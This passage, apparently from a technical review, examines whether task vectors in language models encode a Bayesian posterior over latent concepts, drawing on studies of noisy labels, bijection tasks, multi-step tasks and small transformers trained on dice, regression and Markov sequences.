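They also gradually increased the share of random labels, using Llama 2 70B and the film reviews. The log-likelihood fell as soon as 20% of the labels were random, while accuracy stayed roughly constant until the share reached 60%. With two classes, about half of random labels are right by chance, so when 60% of the labels are random, about 30% are wrong. This pattern resembles the calculation with an inferred noise rate, where three wrong labels out of ten leave the top answer unchanged but reduce its probability to 0.67.

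Consistently flipped labels contain as much information about the mapping as correct ones, whereas random labels contain none. A Bayesian learner that gives the flipped mapping any prior probability should eventually adopt it. In Kossen and colleagues' experiments, Llama 2 70B classified hate speech about as accurately with flipped labels as with ordinary ones, but less confidently. On news topics, its accuracy was 51 points lower with flipped labels. The gap in confidence levelled off as demonstrations accumulated, so adding more seemed unlikely to close it.

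Results for other models also vary by task. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested learned flipped labels on tasks that depend on understanding a given text. But in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), in-context learning did very poorly with flipped answers on a task that asks whether a series of steps leads back to its starting point.

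Wrong outputs harm performance more when the model writes an answer than when it chooses a label. In *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) corrupted 20%, 40% or 60% of the outputs in six datasets for question answering, reading comprehension and code generation. Llama 2 7B performed worse as the share of wrong outputs rose, especially when they were unrelated to the inputs. In one example, a demonstration gave "Earth" as the smallest unit of an organ, and the model answered "Earth" when asked for the smallest unit of living things.

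With noisy outputs, eight demonstrations generally gave worse results than two. This is hard to reconcile with Bayesian learning, at least at the lower noise rates. If most outputs follow one rule and the wrong ones are scattered, a Bayesian learner should become more certain of the rule as it sees more demonstrations.

### Hidden states from noisy prompts

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (*From Compression to Expansion*, 2025) studied how wrong demonstrations affect the hidden state that Hendel and colleagues extract as a task vector. Their tasks included giving the next letter, capitalising a letter and picking the last item of a list. They ran 100 prompts for each task, by default with 15 demonstrations and a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model, and compared how much the hidden states varied within and between tasks.

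Let h̄_t be the average hidden state for task t at some layer, and let var_t be the average squared distance of that task's hidden states from h̄_t. The measure, called task-distance normalized variance (TDNV), is

TDNV = Σ_(t≠t′) (var_t + var_t′) / (2 · ‖h̄_t − h̄_t′‖²)

where the sum runs over all pairs of different tasks. A low value means that each task's vectors lie close together and far from those of other tasks. For example, if two tasks each have a variance of 4 and their averages are 4 units apart, the term for that pair is (4 + 4)/(2 · 16) = 0.25. If the variances rise to 9 and the averages move to within 3 units of each other, the term rises to 1.

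With correct demonstrations, TDNV falls through the early layers and rises in the later ones. The layer where it is lowest is the best one for extracting a task vector. This fall and rise develops during training and is absent from a randomly initialised model.

Accuracy hardly changed until 40% of the demonstrations were wrong and then fell rapidly. TDNV, by contrast, rose at every layer as the noise increased. Its lowest value stayed below 1 as long as the noise was under 40%, so the tasks remained distinguishable. At 100% noise, TDNV no longer fell and then rose across layers. This is evidence that the vectors depend on how inputs and outputs are paired, because a vector that encoded only the layout should have survived the noise. If the wrong outputs came from a common pool, however, the noise would also have removed clues to the task such as capital letters.

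An ideal Bayesian learner should tolerate much more than 40% noise on tasks with many possible answers. Suppose that 80% of the outputs are wrong and spread evenly over the other 25 letters. A correct output then has a probability of 0.2 under "next letter" and 0.8/25 = 0.032 under "copy the letter", a ratio of 6.25. Most wrong outputs are equally likely under both. Three correct demonstrations out of 15 would still favour "next letter" by 6.25³, or about 244 to 1. If the wrong outputs were scattered like this, the rapid decline after 40% reflects a weakness of the model, not a lack of evidence.

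The rise in TDNV fits both readings. As the posterior spreads over more concepts, vectors that encode it should become harder to tell apart. The same would happen if the hidden state were just an average of contributions from the demonstrations. Suppose 40% of the demonstrations have wrong labels and contribute nothing that distinguishes the tasks. The averages for two tasks would then be only 0.6 times as far apart, and the squared distance between them would shrink to 0.36 of its former value. TDNV would nearly triple even if the variance within each task stayed the same.

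Jiang and colleagues corrupted one demonstration at a time and found that late errors raised TDNV and lowered accuracy more than early ones. An error changed the hidden state most at the next demonstration's separator, and the effect faded as correct demonstrations followed.

Kossen and colleagues found a similar preference for recent information when they switched between ordinary and flipped labels halfway through a prompt. A Bayesian learner that assumes one fixed concept and independent demonstrations would weight every position equally, but one that allows the concept to change partway through would rely more on recent demonstrations. The order effect is therefore evidence against only the simplest Bayesian model.

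### Injecting vectors made with wrong labels

Few studies come close to the most direct experiment, which would extract vectors at several levels of label noise, inject them into prompts without demonstrations, and record both accuracy and confidence.

In *Implicit In-context Learning*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested vectors made with random labels. They ran a model on each demonstration separately and, for every layer, averaged the last token's attention and MLP outputs across the demonstrations. They then mixed these averages into the activations for a query, using four weights per layer fitted by gradient descent to the same demonstrations. On nine classification datasets, Llama 2 7B averaged 58% without demonstrations, 75% with this method and 76% with ordinary demonstrations.

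Vectors that Li and colleagues extracted from demonstrations with random labels worked about as well as those from correctly labelled ones. Scrambling the words of the demonstrations or leaving out the formatting words clearly reduced accuracy. Random labels did undermine the method when they were used in the fitting step, which determines how the vector is mixed in. This pattern favours the steering reading for these vectors. It is weaker evidence about task vectors in general, because the model processed each demonstration alone and did not have to combine the evidence from several labels.

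Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, suggest how a vector can work without the mapping. They distinguish recognising which words serve as labels from learning which label belongs to which input, and score each attention head on both. The recognition score is the size of the part of the head's output that points towards the label words. The learning score measures how strongly this part favours the correct label over the others, relative to the part's size.

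Suppose the directions for two labels are perpendicular and have length 1. A head that adds 3 to the correct label and 2 to the wrong one has a recognition score of √13, or about 3.6, and a learning score of (3 − 2)/3.6, or about 0.28. A head that adds 1 to the correct label and subtracts 1 from the wrong one has a lower recognition score of √2, or about 1.4, but a higher learning score of 2/1.4, or about 1.4.

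Yang, Cho and Inoue argue that models perform poorly without demonstrations because their hidden states don't point sufficiently towards the label words. The outputs of recognition heads correct this, which makes them effective task vectors. Demonstrations with random labels still show which words are labels, so we would expect such a vector to still work when extracted from them. This account doesn't explain antonyms, and neither does the constant shift found for film reviews.

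Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, did vary the noise gradually, but they studied steering vectors for traits such as power-seeking. They took 800 pairs of responses, one with the trait and one without, and subtracted the average hidden state of one group from that of the other. Then they swapped the labels in up to 40% of the pairs. If v is the vector from correct pairs and a share p is swapped at random, the expected result is

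(1 − p) · v + p · (−v) = (1 − 2p) · v

The vector should keep its direction but shrink to 60% of its length at 20% noise and to 20% at 40% noise. The measured vectors broadly matched this, changing little in direction but becoming much shorter. Steering became much weaker for most traits when more than 20% of the pairs were swapped. Anderson and colleagues point out that choosing a new steering strength could reverse nearly all of this weakening.

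The factor 1 − 2p also appears in the Bayesian calculation. If the noise rate is known to be 20%, the log-odds after n labels, of which a share p are wrong, are n · (1 − 2p) · ln 4. With two wrong labels out of ten, the log-odds are 60% of what they would be with no wrong labels. A task vector that shrank by the same proportion could encode the log-odds, or it could be a plain average over examples. Changing the number of demonstrations would distinguish these possibilities. With 20% of labels wrong, going from ten to 20 demonstrations doubles the log-odds from 6 ln 4 to 12 ln 4 but leaves the expected average the same.

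### Heads selected for restoring correct answers

Adding function vectors to prompts with shuffled labels raised GPT-J's accuracy from 39% to 91%, but part of this gain comes from Todd and colleagues having selected the attention heads for this effect. The vectors also came from correctly labeled demonstrations, so they added correct evidence to the shuffled prompts. The gain therefore doesn't show what the model would have inferred from those prompts alone.

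The selection of heads can't explain all of the improvement. When Todd and colleagues instead added GPT-J's average hidden state for the task, which doesn't depend on selected heads, accuracy on shuffled prompts still rose to 79.5%. That rise was more than three-quarters of the improvement from the function vector. Function vectors also reached 80% on shuffled prompts for 34 further tasks, at least 16 of which were not among the 18 used to rank the heads.

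Researchers can also select heads without using wrong labels. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks them by how far their average output on a task departs from a baseline computed over general text. Without subtracting the baseline, the top-ranked heads had large outputs unrelated to the task, and their vectors failed completely on capital cities. Testing heads chosen this way on shuffled prompts would avoid the built-in advantage.

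Selecting for correct answers may also distort a vector's confidence, because the ranking favours heads that raise the probability of the correct answer over heads that lower it. In the models Wang studied, disabling the heads that lower it raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 points in all six combinations of model and task. Most of these heads suppressed the correct answer mainly because of the content of the demonstrations and the query, rather than the format.

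If function-vector heads in larger models are similarly divided, a function vector contains mostly the output of the supporting heads. It could then make the model more confident than the demonstrations justify, even if all the heads together encoded the correct posterior.

### Why averages resist noise

Researchers usually build function vectors by averaging over many prompts, which would hide much of the effect of wrong labels. Suppose that each prompt has ten demonstrations and each label has a 40% chance of being wrong. A model that always selected the mapping supported by most of the labels would select the right one in about 63% of prompts and the wrong one in about 17%. The labels would be evenly split in the other 20%. The average vector would still lie closer to the vector for the right mapping than to the vector for the wrong one, and injecting it at a suitable strength could restore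 the right answers.

Averaging also hides label noise on the steering reading. If each prompt's vector is a fixed push plus a disturbance from that prompt's wrong labels, averaging 100 independent prompts reduces the typical disturbance to a tenth. Jiang and colleagues found that an average task vector consistently worked better than vectors from single prompts, which fits both explanations. Using Todd and colleagues' method on noisy prompts would hide even more of the noise, because it keeps only prompts that the model answers correctly and so would discard many of those where wrong labels misled it.

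Models may also do some averaging within a single prompt. In *Learning to grok* (2024), a four-layer transformer trained on modular arithmetic was robust to about 40% wrong labels in long prompts, while a two-layer one was not. The results suggested that the larger model used a weighted average of its examples.

Jiang and colleagues analysed a simplified one-layer attention model. After K demonstrations, the model's expected output at the query is a weighted average of the output without demonstrations, with weight 1/(K + 1), and the output that unlimited demonstrations would produce, with weight K/(K + 1). The task vectors in their language model approached a limit at a rate of roughly 1/(K + 1).

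The rate of convergence alone doesn't distinguish an average from a posterior that includes the noise rate. A posterior over a fixed list of concepts approaches certainty exponentially, so slower convergence seems to count against the latent-concept reading. But if a learner also infers the noise rate, its predictions approach certainty much more slowly. By the coin formula, after K correct labels and no wrong ones, it still gives the wrong label a probability of 1/(K + 2).

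### Measurements that would separate the readings

A better test would use single prompts and labels with no familiar meaning. When Kossen and colleagues replaced "negative" and "positive" with A and B, models learned both possible assignments about equally well. Merely promoting the label words was enough for film reviews, but it would not be enough in this test.

The table gives the probability of the right label after injecting a vector extracted from a single prompt with ten demonstrations. The full-posterior column assumes that the learner infers the noise rate as before, but "right" now means the assignment the researcher started with.

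| Labels in the prompt | Vector encodes the full posterior | Vector encodes only the most probable mapping | Vector only promotes the label words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten right | 0.92 | High | About 0.50 |
| Eight right, two wrong | 0.75 | As high as with ten right | About 0.50 |
| Five right, five wrong | 0.50 | High or low, depending on the prompt | About 0.50 |
| Ten flipped | 0.08 | Low | About 0.50 |

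Random and flipped labels would have different effects only if the vector carried information about the mapping. If they did, the model's confidence with eight right labels would show whether the vector also carried uncertainty about the mapping. Researchers would have to set the injection strength on clean prompts and keep it fixed, because retuning it at each noise level could restore confidence that the wrong labels should have removed.

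## Tasks and queries that one fixed vector does not cover

If a task vector encodes the inferred concept, one vector should be enough for any task the model can learn from demonstrations, whatever the query. However, researchers have found tasks that the model can perform with demonstrations in its prompt but performs poorly with a single injected vector.

### The task vector as a representative demonstration

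Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that an injected task vector acts as a single demonstration, which the model forms as a weighted sum of the real ones. In the 2026 conference version, they claim only that the vector encodes one representative demonstration distilled from the originals. On this view, the vector is evidence, and the later layers must still infer the task from it.

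Their argument begins with small transformers that learn linear regression in context. Each task is a matrix W, each demonstration is a pair of vectors x and y = Wx, and the model has to predict Wx for a new x. The transformers use linear attention, a simplified form that is easier to analyse. Every demonstration takes up three tokens: x, a blank token in place of the arrow, and y. Dong and colleagues derived a family of weight settings at which the gradient of the training error is essentially zero, and the weights of their trained models matched it. Such a model works as follows:

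1. The first layer joins each x to its y.
2. The same layer writes a weighted sum of all the demonstrations to each arrow. With weights β_i, the arrow's state contains x̄ = Σ_i β_i x_i and ȳ = Σ_i β_i y_i.
3. The later layers estimate W from the pairs. With one such layer, the estimate is proportional to Σ_i y_i x_iᵀ.

Suppose we copy the state at the last arrow into a prompt that contains only a query. The prompt then has one demonstration, the pair (x̄, ȳ), so the estimate of W is proportional to ȳx̄ᵀ. This matrix maps a query x to ȳ multiplied by the number x̄ᵀx, so every output is a multiple of ȳ and the matrix has rank one. When Dong and colleagues injected the state this way in their linear transformers, it worked about as well as one real demonstration.

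In this setting a task vector can't encode the posterior over W. A Bayesian learner needs the sums Σ_i y_i x_iᵀ and Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ, which contain 16 and 10 distinct numbers in the four-dimensional tasks that Dong and colleagues used, while x̄ and ȳ together contain only eight. The arrows' states don't improve the predictions, since the transformers did about equally well on prompts without arrows. Dong and colleagues show that these states become useful when training randomly drops tokens, because they back up the demonstrations. A model could therefore contain a usable task vector that it doesn't need in an ordinary run.

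Pretrained language models show some of the same signs. The final arrow attended broadly to the outputs of the demonstrations just before the layer where injection worked best. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* also reports that a model's representation of the task is approximately a sum of one contribution per demonstration, and that clear demonstrations contribute more than ambiguous ones. But Bayesian updating would produce a similar pattern, because each demonstration adds a term to the log-odds, and the term for an ambiguous demonstration is close to zero.

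### Switching between upper and lower case

To test the rank-one limit, Dong and colleagues used what they call bijection tasks, which combine a one-to-one mapping with its inverse. For example, the correct completion of "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →" is "d". Each query has exactly one right answer, unlike in the task superposition that Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) studied in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, where a prompt supports several tasks at once.

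A small example shows why one averaged demonstration isn't enough. Two numbers represent each character. The first is 1 for the letter A, and the second is −1 for lower case or 1 for upper case, so "a" is (1, −1) and "A" is (1, 1). The demonstrations are "a → A" and "A → a". If the model keeps them separate, the average of y_i x_iᵀ is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and −1, which keeps the letter and flips the case. If it averages the demonstrations first, x̄ and ȳ are both (1, 0), and ȳ x̄ᵀ is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0, which keeps the letter but erases the case.

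| Query | Correct answer | From two separate demonstrations | From one averaged demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" = (1, −1) | "A" = (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| "A" = (1, 1) | "a" = (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |

Using different weights doesn't help, because the two correct answers are not multiples of each other. Dong and colleagues prove that a rank-one matrix can map x to y and y back to x only if y = x or y = −x.

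They then tested Llama 7B with ten demonstrations per prompt. The table shows the accuracy of task vectors in each direction and on the combined task. It also shows the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning on the combined task.

| Task | Vector, forwards | Vector, backwards | Vector, both ways | Demonstrations, both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 91% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
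| English to French | 84% | 70% | 35% | 54% |
| English to Italian | 78% | 74% | 47% | 70% |
| English to Spanish | 88% | 75% | 43% | 64% |
| "go" to "going" | 95% | 97% | 41% | 80% |
| "go" to "went" | 91% | 96% | 33% | 52% |
| "go" to "gone" | 82% | 65% | 33% | 55% |
| Singular to plural | 78% | 89% | 51% | 76% |
| Copy a letter | | | 98% | 100% |
| Antonyms | | | 73% | 83% |

The vector fails most clearly on case switching. The model never made a mistake with demonstrations, but with the vector it tended to give the right letter in the wrong case. Most of the other combined tasks were hard even with demonstrations, so the vector's failure on them is less informative. On "go" and "went", for example, the model's 52% accuracy with demonstrations is about what it would get if it knew both mappings and picked one at random.

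Dong and colleagues match the two exceptions, copying and antonyms, to the cases y = x and y = −x. The match is loose for antonyms. "Hot" and "cold" might be opposite points on a line, but for a rank-one matrix to handle "tall" and "short" too, they would have to lie on the same line.

Taken literally, the rank-one limit would also rule out many one-way tasks. A rank-one matrix generally couldn't capitalise both "a" and "b", because the vectors for "A" and "B" needn't be multiples of each other. Since the injected vector capitalised 91% of letters, the model presumably takes the letter from the query and uses the vector only to change the case. A plain steering vector could do that. In the two-number description, adding (0, 2) turns "a" into "A" and would also capitalise every other lower-case letter. Switching case would require adding (0, 2) to lower-case letters and (0, −2) to capitals,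 which no fixed shift can do. The steering interpretation can therefore explain why the vector works in one direction but fails when a task requires both, without assuming an averaged demonstration.

The dummy query could also be responsible. If the extraction prompt ends in "d →", the copied state may contain the instruction "capitalise" instead of "switch the case". It would then be right for lower-case queries and wrong for capitals. Averaged over the first eight tasks in the table, vectors reached 84.5% in a single direction and half that, 42.3%, on the combined task. We would expect this if the vector always carried out one direction, but a random choice of direction would give the same average. Sorting the results by dummy query would separate these explanations. With a fixed direction, case switching should succeed when the dummy and the real query have the same case and fail otherwise,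 while with a random choice the accuracy should be about half either way.

The result is a problem for the latent-concept reading if the concept is "switch the case", because that is a single rule and one vector should encode it. The model might instead have only the concepts "to upper case" and "to lower case" and use the query to choose between them. Xie and colleagues' account allows this, since the query also counts as evidence. But the vector would then depend on the query, so it couldn't replace the demonstrations for all queries.

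### Injecting a vector at every arrow

As a remedy, Dong and colleagues injected several vectors. For a prompt with N demonstrations and a query, they made N + 1 task vectors from separate sets of demonstrations and put one at each arrow. These are the results for bijection tasks in Llama 13B:

| Demonstrations in the prompt | No vector | Vector at the last arrow | Vector at every arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
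| 0 | 8.3% | 50.7% | |
| 1 | 44.8% | 60.4% | 61.8% |
| 2 | 56.5% | 62.4% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 62.2% | 66.5% | 68.1% |
| 4 | 67.2% | 70.4% | 72.5% |

The additional vectors raised accuracy by only 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points. We might expect a larger gain if rank were the main obstacle, but the prompts' real demonstrations already give the model more than one pair. Injecting several vectors into a prompt whose demonstrations have uninformative outputs would be a stronger test.

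The same experiments cast some doubt on the comparison with a single demonstration. With no demonstrations in the prompt, one injected vector reached 86% on algorithmic tasks, 74% on translation and 85% on linguistic tasks such as verb forms, while one real demonstration reached 74%, 58% and 56%. The two were about equal only on knowledge tasks, such as capitals, at 69% and 70%. The vector might do better because it is distilled from ten demonstrations and is clearer than any one of them, but then it isn't an ordinary demonstration, and the linear model doesn't predict how much better it should be.

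### Sensitivity to the dummy query

In practice, the choice of dummy query matters a great deal, although a vector that encodes the posterior should hardly depend on it after ten demonstrations.

In *In-Context Learning State Vector with Inner and Momentum Optimization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) collect the attention outputs at the last arrow from every layer up to a chosen one, and call the result a state vector. Injecting an unmodified state vector has the same effect as injecting Hendel and colleagues' task vector. On three tasks with Llama 2 7B, they varied either the demonstrations or the dummy query, using 100 different choices, and accuracy varied more with the dummy query. Including layers beyond the 14th made the vectors worse, and they suggest this is because later layers add the model's answer to the dummy query.

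Each demonstration has its own arrow, and its input can serve as another dummy query. Li, Liu and colleagues therefore averaged the state vectors from the last seven arrows of the prompt. When the new prompt had no demonstrations, averaging raised mean accuracy over six tasks from 53.7% to 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for ordinary in-context learning. Accuracy also varied less across random seeds. In naming a landmark's country, mean accuracy rose from 57.8% to 81.0%, and its standard deviation over five seeds fell from 26.3 points to 1.7.

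As with wrong labels, averaging seems to reduce what is specific to each vector and keep what the vectors share. The sensitivity to the dummy query is therefore at least partly due to a flaw in how the vectors are extracted.

The improvement from averaging is still hard to reconcile with the view that a vector contains only the posterior. The earlier arrows follow fewer demonstrations, so including them should make the posterior less certain. Averaging helps anyway, which suggests that a single vector contains a lot of unrelated information. For bijections, averaging could hurt, because it would mix arrows that require opposite directions.

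### Vectors made for each query

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Task Vectors for Large Language Models*, make new vectors for every query. They feed the query to GPT-2, a small language model with 137 million parameters, and a linear layer converts GPT-2's final hidden state into one vector for each layer of Llama 3 8B. They train GPT-2 and the linear layer on questions with correct answers and leave Llama's weights unchanged.

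On 20 tasks, these vectors averaged 62.1%, compared with 55.2% for 16 demonstrations in the prompt and 43.5% for ELICIT, which retrieves a stored task vector from a library. Kang and colleagues attribute the improvement to adapting the vector to the query, but their method also learned from labelled data. Training may account for much of the improvement over ELICIT. In their comparison, LoRA, which learns a small, fixed change to the model's weights, scored 12.5 points higher than ELICIT, at 56.0%, while the adaptive vectors scored 18.6 points higher. Yang and colleagues' learned vectors also outperformed extracted ones at several layers and positions, without changing from query to query.

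A vector computed from the query can contain part of the answer. In the Bayesian formula, it might encode some of p(y | x, z) instead of the concept z. The adaptive vectors also did well on five tasks that were not in the training data, averaging 63.4% against ELICIT's 45.6%, so GPT-2 hadn't just memorised the training tasks. But GPT-2 is given no demonstrations when it makes a vector, and the prompts include instructions for the task, so the vectors can't encode a concept inferred from demonstrations. It is also unclear how much of the answer is in Kwon and colleagues' vectors, which a linear map computes from the query. One could measure the benefit of adapting to the query by training a single fixed vector per task on the same data.

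### Tasks with several steps

Most studies of task vectors use a few dozen tasks with short answers. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026) built a set of 3,096 tasks, each with 30 input-output pairs, and used it to test Hendel and colleagues' method on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B. A language model graded the answers from 0 to 10 for format and for correctness, and its grades agreed well with a human grader's on a sample of 50.

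The vectors worked well for single-step tasks such as rewriting a sentence as a command. They often failed on tasks with several steps, even when six demonstrations were enough for the model to succeed. For example, Llama was asked to categorise "Banana, Pen, Shark". With demonstrations, it answered "Banana: Fruit" and so on, but with the vector it only repeated the three words in different orders.

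Tikhonov and colleagues examined one such task more closely. The model had to turn a description of a car into a record with its colour, city and model. They compared one vector injected at the arrow with a series of vectors, each copied from the matching position in a demonstration's output and injected just before the model produced the next item. The table gives the average probability of the correct token over 100 descriptions:

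| Next token | No vector | One vector at the arrow | Vector from the matching position |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| The word "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| The word "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The results for the field names are weak evidence, because the names are the same in every record. A hidden state from just before "color" already contains the prediction "color", so injecting it may only copy that prediction. The results for the values are more interesting. In one example, a state from just before "green" in a demonstration made the model write "gray" for a grey car, so the state seems to have carried something like "give the colour" rather than the colour itself.

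The comparison gives the matching vectors an advantage, because Tikhonov and colleagues injected them where they were needed. Adding the single vector again at every new token, as Todd and colleagues did in ordinary sentences, would show whether that vector lacks the information or its effect doesn't reach the later tokens.

Several vectors are also compatible with a single concept. In Xie and colleagues' model, the concept stays fixed through a document while a hidden Markov model moves from one state to the next. The concept here could be the whole record format, and the state could be the next field. The vectors for colour, city and model would then differ, but they should share a part that identifies the format.

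### Rules that need several demonstrations

In *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that a single task vector can fail even on tasks with one step and two possible answers. In one of these tasks, a string of random characters gets the label 1 if it has more than five characters and 0 otherwise. No single demonstration reveals the cut-off, so the model has to combine several.

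They compared two ways of transferring the task. A "global" vector comes from the position just before the answer to the query, as in Hendel and colleagues' method. "Local" vectors come from the label positions of all the demonstrations, and replace the states at the same positions in a prompt with different demonstrations and random labels. For vectors from individual prompts, the accuracies were:

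| Model and task | Demonstrations | Global vector | Local vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, capitals | 86% | 83% | 80% |
| LLaMA 7B, string length | 80% | 55% | 65% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, string length | 86% | 62% | 72% |

Guessing between the labels would give 50% on string length, so in LLaMA 7B the local vectors recovered half of the improvement over guessing, and the global vector only a sixth. With the global vector, the models often produced neither label. In Vicuna 7B, however, on judging whether a point (x, y) has y ≥ x, a global vector averaged over many prompts reached 80%, well above both the local vectors and the demonstrations, which reached 57%. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that neither kind of vector works consistently and that they don't know why.

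The concept in the string task is a cut-off in length for strings of one to ten characters, which is small enough to fit in one vector. Suppose the demonstrations show that strings of three and four characters get the label 0, and strings of seven and eight get 1. The label must then change after four, five or six characters. If these cut-offs are equally likely, a string of five characters gets the label 1 with probability 1/3, and a string of six with probability 2/3. A model could compute this posterior and store it at the last position, but it could also leave the evidence at the demonstrations and compare each new string with them.

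An ablation supports the second possibility for this task. As Zheng and colleagues set the states at more of the label positions to zero, accuracy fell gradually. For capitals, accuracy held up until they had zeroed all of them. This fits a model that recognises a familiar relation from any one demonstration but needs many demonstrations to place a cut-off. Its predictions could still be Bayesian, as with the coin-tossing program that keeps only two counters, but it would not represent the concept in the global vector.

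### What would rescue the latent-concept reading

A defender of the latent-concept reading could blame the extraction method. *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (Saglam, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds a single vector as a weighted sum of attention heads, with learned weights. A method like this might find information that a copied hidden state misses, but to support the defense it would have to produce one vector that switches letter case in both directions. Researchers should learn the weights on some bijections and test them on others, because weights fitted to a task's correct answers could produce a vector that steers the model well but encodes no inferred concept. They should also use tasks that the model performs well with demonstrations. Han and colleagues found that the quality of a model's task encoding predicts its in-context accuracy, so a task the model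 performs poorly, such as converting between "go" and "went", may have no clear encoding to extract.

The concept might instead be spread over several positions or layers. Small transformers trained from scratch sometimes encode tasks only weakly or in no single place, according to *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025). In Dong and colleagues' linear transformers, several positions together can hold what one position can't. Write x̄_j and ȳ_j for the weighted sums at arrow j. For the best two-layer model, their result about the weights implies that

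Σ_j ȳ_j x̄_jᵀ ∝ Σ_i y_i x_iᵀ

so the arrows jointly preserve the sum that the model needs to estimate W. But n demonstrations and a query have n + 1 arrows. The model has rewritten the demonstrations without compressing them, and even a complete copy of them would be enough for prediction. This defence therefore needs a fixed number of states that carry the task however many demonstrations there are, and that change the task when researchers swap them between prompts. Even then, the concept would belong to the whole set of states and not to any one task vector.

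The remaining defence is that some tasks have several latent variables, each with its own vector. This defence has to come with predictions about what each vector does. For the car records, moving the state from just before the colour to just before the city should make the model write the colour there. For case switching, a vector extracted with a lower-case dummy query should make the model capitalise, and one extracted with an upper-case query should make it write in lower case. Without such predictions, one could explain any failure by adding another latent variable.

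## Small transformers whose correct posterior is known

Nobody can calculate the correct posterior for a pretrained language model, because nobody has a full list of its possible concepts or knows how common each one was in the training text. Researchers can instead train a small transformer on sequences they generate themselves. They choose the concepts, how often each one occurs and the probability of the data under each one, so they can use Bayes' rule to calculate the exact posterior after every token. Comparing the hidden states with that posterior is a much more specific test than checking whether a vector raises accuracy.

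### Dice, regression and Markov chains

Yan and colleagues trained transformers on three kinds of sequences, each with a hidden task that plays the part of the latent concept:

- Dice: the task is a set of probabilities for the six faces of a biased die, and each token is one roll.
- Linear regression: the task is a list of six weights. The model sees random inputs of six numbers, each followed by its weighted sum plus some noise.
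- Markov chains: the task is a table with the probability of moving from each of six states to each of the others, and each token is the current state.

The dice and Markov models had six layers and 128-dimensional hidden states, while the regression model had 16 layers. In the main experiments, each model saw only three tasks in training, all equally common. The dice and Markov sequences have no separate demonstrations and query, since every token is evidence about the task and the model predicts the next token at every position.

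For dice, the posterior probability of task k after the rolls s₁ to s_t is

α_k = p_k(s₁) · … · p_k(s_t) / Σ_j p_j(s₁) · … · p_j(s_t)

where p_k(s) is the probability of face s under task k.

### Task vectors as the corners of a triangle

To get the vector for task k, Yan and colleagues average the hidden states near the end of many sequences from that task and subtract the average over all tasks:

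θ_k = E[h | task k] − E[h]

They then propose that the hidden state at position t has three parts:

h_t ≈ μ_t + Σ_k β_k θ_k + ν(s_t)

Here μ_t is the average hidden state at that position, and ν(s_t) depends only on the current token. The weights β_k can't be negative and add up to 1. Yan and colleagues break the proposal into four properties, each stronger than the one before:

1. Stability: after enough tokens, the hidden state depends only on the task and the current token.
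2. Decoupling: the task and the current token make separate contributions, which add up.
3. Interpolation: when there is less evidence, the task part is a weighted average of the task vectors.
4. Posterior alignment: the weights in that average are the posterior probabilities, so β_k ≈ α_k.

The usual extraction methods take the first property for granted. Only the fourth concerns Bayes' rule.

As an example, suppose that dice A, B and C land on six with probability 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that the other five faces of each die are equally likely. Let the task vectors be θ_A = (2, 0), θ_B = (−1, 1) and θ_C = (−1, −1), which add up to zero, as they must after subtracting the average. If the fourth property holds, the hidden state changes as follows:

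| Rolls so far | Posterior for A, B and C | Task part of the hidden state | Probability of a six |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | (0, 0) | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | (0.80, 0.20) | 0.46 |
| 6, 6 | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 | (1.35, 0.17) | 0.53 |
| 6, 6, 2 | 0.67, 0.29, 0.04 | (1.00, 0.25) | 0.49 |

The three task vectors are the corners of a triangle. The state starts at its centre, moves towards A with each six, and moves back a little after the 2. Each point in the triangle corresponds to exactly one set of weights, so one could recover the whole posterior from the state. If the model kept only the most probable concept, the state would be at corner A after the first six and stay there.

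Yan and colleagues mention a close precedent, *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream* (Shai and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a linear map from a transformer's hidden states to the correct "belief states" of a single hidden Markov process. A belief state is the posterior over the process's current hidden state. That state can change with every token, whereas a task stays fixed for the whole sequence, but both papers share the idea that a transformer stores a posterior as a position in a geometric figure.

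### Comparing the weights with the exact posterior

In all three experiments, and at every layer Yan and colleagues report, the task and the current token together explained more than 91% of the variance in the hidden states at the end of a sequence. The weighted average of task vectors also fitted well at most layers and positions. The main exceptions were the last two layers of the Markov model, where it explained only 60% and 52% of the variance.

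The weights followed the exact posterior closely as evidence accumulated. At layer 3 of the Markov model, they accounted for 98% of the variation in the posterior, and the largest weight was on the most probable task at nearly every position. Random vectors of the same length accounted for 16% of the variation.

For dice, however, such a match can't show whether the hidden state stores the posterior or only the prediction. The correct prediction is an average of the three dice's probabilities, weighted by the posterior. A hidden state that stored only the six predicted probabilities would therefore also lie in a triangle, and fitting it would give the same weights.

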